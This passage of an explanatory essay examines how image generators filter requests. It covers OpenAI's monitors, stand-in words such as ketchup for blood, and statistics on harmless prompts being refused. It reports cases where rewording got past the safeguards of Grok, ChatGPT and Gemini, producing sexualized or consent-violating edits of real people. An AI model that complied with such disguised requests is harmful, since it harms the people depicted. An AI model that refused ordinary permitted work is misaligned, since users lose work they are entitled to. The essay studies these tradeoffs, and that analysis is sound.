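In September 2026 OpenAI released two newer generators, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company changed the monitor that checks requests and pictures, training it to reason about the intent of a prompt as well as the rules. A language model also checks each request before generation, and the system analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt to detect malicious edits. A monitor that considers intent could in principle recognise that a request for a lot of ketchup in a bedroom may be meant to produce a picture of blood.

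Whether it does so reliably is unknown, because this card doesn't report visual synonyms separately either. On a fixed set of hostile prompts, 1.09% ended with an unsafe picture shown to the user for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare. The figure for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%. None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, overall or for any type of content. (The April card counted outcomes in another way, so its figures can't serve as an earlier point on the same scale.)

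For violence and gore, the category closest to the ketchup example, Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 0.64% of prompts, while Flare and Images 2.0 did so for 1.93%. These percentages are consistent with three unsafe pictures against nine out of 467 prompts, and with counts this small, even a threefold difference may not be statistically significant.

Safety also depends on the filters much more for some types of content than for others. With Sunburst, 87.7% of the prompts about hate produced a safe picture, and the filters blocked 11.9%. For sexual content, only 10.4% produced a safe picture, and the filters blocked 89.1%. Little else would therefore stop a visual synonym for sexual content that got past the filters.

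### Rewording in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent scandal over generated pictures mostly involved requests that nobody had disguised. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualized pictures of women. The estimate reflects how little Grok refused and doesn't measure how often stand-ins get past filters.

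Stand-ins became useful once xAI began to refuse requests. In mid-January the company announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the measures stopped some of the more obvious requests but that creative wording still got round them. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* describes users replacing explicit terms with indirect ones as X tightened its restrictions. Copyleaks has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, but its account fits Engadget's.

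In June 2026 the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, had got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualized pictures by slightly changing a widely known prompt template. The prompt did not directly request such pictures, and Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, described the instruction as completely innocent, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). OpenAI added safeguards against that type of prompt, but the researchers said they then found other ways through. It isn't clear that the template worked by visual resemblance, so it may have exploited a different weakness with the same result.

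In October 2026 the Guardian published a test in which its reporters asked chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok complied with the plain request, as Young (2026) also reported in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*. Google's Gemini refused, replying that it could not alter a person's appearance without their consent. It then removed the hijab when the reporters made a differently worded request about how the woman should look. The second request did not mention removing the hijab, but the edit needed her consent just as much as before. OpenAI, xAI and Google declined to comment to the Guardian, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026).

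## What filtering costs and what it cannot decide

### Harmless requests refused

Around the year 400, the poet Prudentius wrote 48 short descriptions of biblical scenes, possibly to accompany wall paintings. In *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words*, the art historian Zweig (2025) describes using them as prompts for DALL·E 2, which refused many. One it refused describes the Adoration of the Magi, a common scene in Christmas displays. The passage mentions a virgin, a breast and a womb, but none of it is sexual. Zweig changed these words one at a time and got a picture only after rewording the first two and cutting the third.

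DALL·E 2 drew the crucifixion when Zweig gave only its title, but refused a plain description of the nails and the wound. Both prompts were for the same scene, but the filter treated them differently because of their wording. Ketchup gets through as a stand-in for blood for the same reason, but in Zweig's case the filter wrongly refused someone who wanted nothing forbidden.

One scholar's experience can't show how common such refusals are. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test. They had a language model write harmless prompts that sound risky, and mostly kept those that another model was inclined to refuse. This left 4,600 prompts in nine categories, including violence, privacy and copyright. They also rewrote some of these to make 1,785 openly harmful prompts. They tried the harmful prompts and a sample of the harmless ones on four generators. The table lists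 DALL·E 3 twice because it behaved differently in ChatGPT and in the version for software developers. The researchers counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the generator refused or drew something harmless.

| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, developers' version | 18.5% | 67.4% |
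| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Generators that handled harmful prompts more safely tended to refuse more harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and refusal of harmless prompts, where 1 would mean the generators ranked in the same order on both. But the developers' version of DALL·E 3 did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures, so a better filter can reduce both kinds of error.

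In the category of illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro both refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. DALL·E 3 refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. Rewording the harmless prompts reduced refusals, but in this category only 44% of the new versions kept the original meaning.

These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts likely to provoke a refusal. The researchers also deliberately left out visual synonyms, which they regarded as human misuse rather than harmless requests. It's therefore unclear how often a filter trained to catch visual synonyms would block requests for real ketchup. The AEGIS study, with five harmless look-alikes per concept, was too small to settle this.

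Newer generators still refuse harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. A team at the University of Chicago examined more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative AI. Users generally thought the tools blocked obviously malicious content well, but fiction writers complained of refusals over violence in historical and fantasy stories. The team also found that few companies' policies explained how to appeal.

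### Why rare misuse makes filters look bad

Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless requests if forbidden ones are rare. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 of every 1,000,000 requests seek a forbidden image, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 forbidden requests blocked

0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980 harmless requests blocked

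Only 950 of the 20,930 blocked requests, or 4.5%, deserved it. For every forbidden request that the filter stops, it also stops 21 harmless ones. In general, if π is the share of requests that seek a forbidden image, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is:

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

If 0.1% of prompts are harmful (π = 0.001) and the filter catches 95% of them (*r* = 0.95), the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% before most blocks were correct. Raising recall to 100% would barely help, because it would add only 50 correct blocks per million prompts, and most blocks would still be mistakes.

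Now suppose that the 50 missed requests all use visual synonyms, and that the developer adds every stand-in it can think of to a blocklist. These are ordinary words for food, drink, paint and so on. If they appear in just 1% of the harmless requests that the filter used to allow, the longer list blocks about 9,790 more of them. Even if the added words catch all 50 missed requests, which they won't, they block 196 harmless requests for each forbidden one they catch, compared with 21 for the original filter.

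As the list grew, the ratio of forbidden requests caught to innocent requests blocked would probably get worse. A developer would add the most popular stand-ins first, so later words would catch fewer forbidden requests while still blocking people who used those words literally. Those people would have no reason to expect a block and would have to work out what caused it.

A developer can soften this by checking the finished picture more carefully when a prompt contains a suspicious word, instead of refusing the request. This takes more computing time, but someone who asks for a hamburger usually gets a picture of one. It also leaves the harder decision to the person or system that judges the picture.

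### What a picture is for

The same image of a shirt soaked in red could be a costume reference for a film, an illustration for a first-aid course, a threat meant for a former partner or a picture of spilled ketchup.

One answer is to judge only the picture, not the prompt. Viewers rarely see the prompt, so any shock they feel comes from the picture. This also treats users equally, however they word their requests. Zweig would have avoided the argument over Prudentius's vocabulary under this approach.

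A developer who looks only at a picture can't tell its purpose, and so must treat the film prop and the threat alike. OpenAI had a similar problem with early DALL·E 3, when it counted some images of nudity in a medical context as harmful outputs that broke its rules. Cheng and colleagues found that violence and sexual content are often evident from the picture, but that a picture which invades someone's privacy or expresses discrimination may look innocent without its prompt. They therefore gave their automated graders both the picture and the prompt.

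That is the main argument for judging the request as well. Its wording is often the developer's only evidence of purpose. The developer has a reason to allow a wound diagram requested for nursing students, and a reason to refuse even a mild picture if the request mentions frightening a named person.

But users can write whatever they like. In the tests for *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, some models that had refused harmless requests accepted them once the researchers added that the content was fictitious. This was true, but a filter could hardly have checked it. Even a true explanation offers no protection once the picture leaves the service, because somebody else can post the film prop with a false caption, and viewers won't know what the first user wanted it for.

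Whether a filter should judge the image alone or also consider the request depends on the rule. For a rule against realistic gore, the image is enough, and a cleverly worded prompt shouldn't change the verdict. For a rule against threats or harassment, the developer needs to know how the image will be used, and the request is a poor but sometimes helpful guide to that. Accepting the user's explanation makes sense where a mistake would do little damage, but no explanation should justify a sexual image of a real person who has not consented.

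In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written when ChatGPT gained a new image generator in March 2025, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described a shift away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards preventing real-world harm. By September 2026 OpenAI had also changed how it evaluated its filters, replacing a list of categories with an assessment of the risk of actual harm. This should reduce needless refusals, but it also requires the filter to predict what people will do with a picture, which is harder than recognising what is in it.

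### Removing pictures from the training data

Filtering the training data avoids judging individual requests, but it also discards acceptable images. OpenAI set its filters for DALL·E 2 to catch as much violent and sexual material as possible, accepting many false positives. It reasoned that adding new material to a model later would be much easier than removing what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

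OpenAI compared two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one trained on all the data and one on the filtered data, and found that filtering had created or amplified demographic biases. When prompted for a chief executive, a model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, while a filtered one drew almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in the dataset's captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves might be biased.

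To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more influence during training. It trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and then gave each picture the weight:

*w* = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gave a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the picture looked like a kind that the filters had made scarcer. It received a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the model learned from it as though the dataset contained four copies. OpenAI kept the classifier weak so that it would recognise broad kinds of picture rather than learn the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" differed from their original levels by only about 1%.

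Reweighting can't restore a kind of picture that the filters have removed entirely, and word counts are only a rough measure of what a model draws. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for particularly important types, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against drawing women.

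Later research suggests that filters other than OpenAI's also have side effects. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, found that removing pictures of children also changed what models drew for related words such as "playground", "woman" and "mother". *Pristine Models* (2026) describes a way to train on the whole dataset while confining what a model learns about unwanted concepts to a component that the developer can remove. That would preserve useful visual information but, like concept erasure, might still let users request ketchup as a stand-in for blood.

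In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found that filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data reduced a model's unsafe output but did not eliminate it. They trained the same model on datasets that differed mainly in their share of unsafe pictures, then tested each version on 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them designed to elicit unsafe pictures. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, 26.4% of the generated pictures were unsafe. When no training pictures were labelled unsafe, 16.6% of the generated pictures were still unsafe. On the harmless prompts, the share was about 1% regardless of the training data.

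Unsafe pictures that the filter missed explain little of that remainder. When the researchers discarded every picture that any of four classifiers considered unsafe, the rate fell only to 13.6%. They attribute much of the rest to the model's ability to combine things it learned from safe pictures, as it would combine a sleeping horse with a red pool. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 generators and found that those better at following instructions were more prone to such combinations. They also found that filters failed on new combinations.

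Friedrich and colleagues measured no loss of picture quality from filtering, but their scores covered realism, agreement with the prompt and general appeal. A model could do well on all three and still draw every chief executive as a man, so their finding need not contradict OpenAI's experience.

### What a developer can do after a miss

Account enforcement is based on a person's record rather than a single request, so occasional mistakes matter less. Suppose someone makes 20 harmless requests, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, as in the invented example. Only about one such person in 26,000 would be blocked five or more times. Someone who repeatedly asked for forbidden pictures would soon be blocked more than five times.

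Wrongful blocks are not independent, however, because the same person's work can trigger them repeatedly. Zweig could have reached five in an afternoon of working through Prudentius, and so could a horror illustrator. A company that suspends accounts automatically would therefore punish some people for their profession. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated detection with human review and suspends some accounts when it finds continuing misuse. The same approach could work for visual synonyms, but a user whose requests all pass has no refusals on record, so the company would have to find the pictures in a later review or hear about them from someone else. Suspending the account can stop the user from making more pictures there, but the company can't recall any that the user has already downloaded.

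Provenance marks stay with the picture after it leaves the service. OpenAI uses C2PA metadata, which records in the file where the picture came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. According to OpenAI's help page, the metadata can hold more detail, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public tool for checking pictures, which the company later extended to audio.

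These marks are useful when the harm depends on people believing the picture. If someone passes off a ketchup scene as a photograph of a real attack, a journalist can check the file and expose the lie. The marks don't help a viewer upset by the gore itself, and they don't show whether the picture was made as a prop or a threat. Finding no mark proves little, because OpenAI's checker works only on files that OpenAI's tools have processed and that still carry a signal it can read. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* also noted, when OpenAI announced the scheme, that it doesn't cover pictures from other companies' generators.

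A company can also limit how many people can use the generator. In 2022 Jang wrote that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 new DALL·E 2 users a week while it improved its safety system. With fewer users, fewer people can exploit a newly discovered visual synonym before the company responds. But the limit also keeps out many people with harmless uses. At that pace a service would need 19 years to reach a million people, so the limit suits a trial better than a finished product.

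All of these measures depend on a company running the generator. Someone who downloads an open model can remove the filters that came with it, has no account to lose and doesn't have to add a mark. Friedrich and colleagues therefore regard choices made in training as more durable, since they are part of the model itself. But Creţu and colleagues concluded that the data filtering they tested gave no protection once people had the weights and could train the model further. A person running an unfiltered model also doesn't need a visual synonym, because they can use the word "blood" directly.
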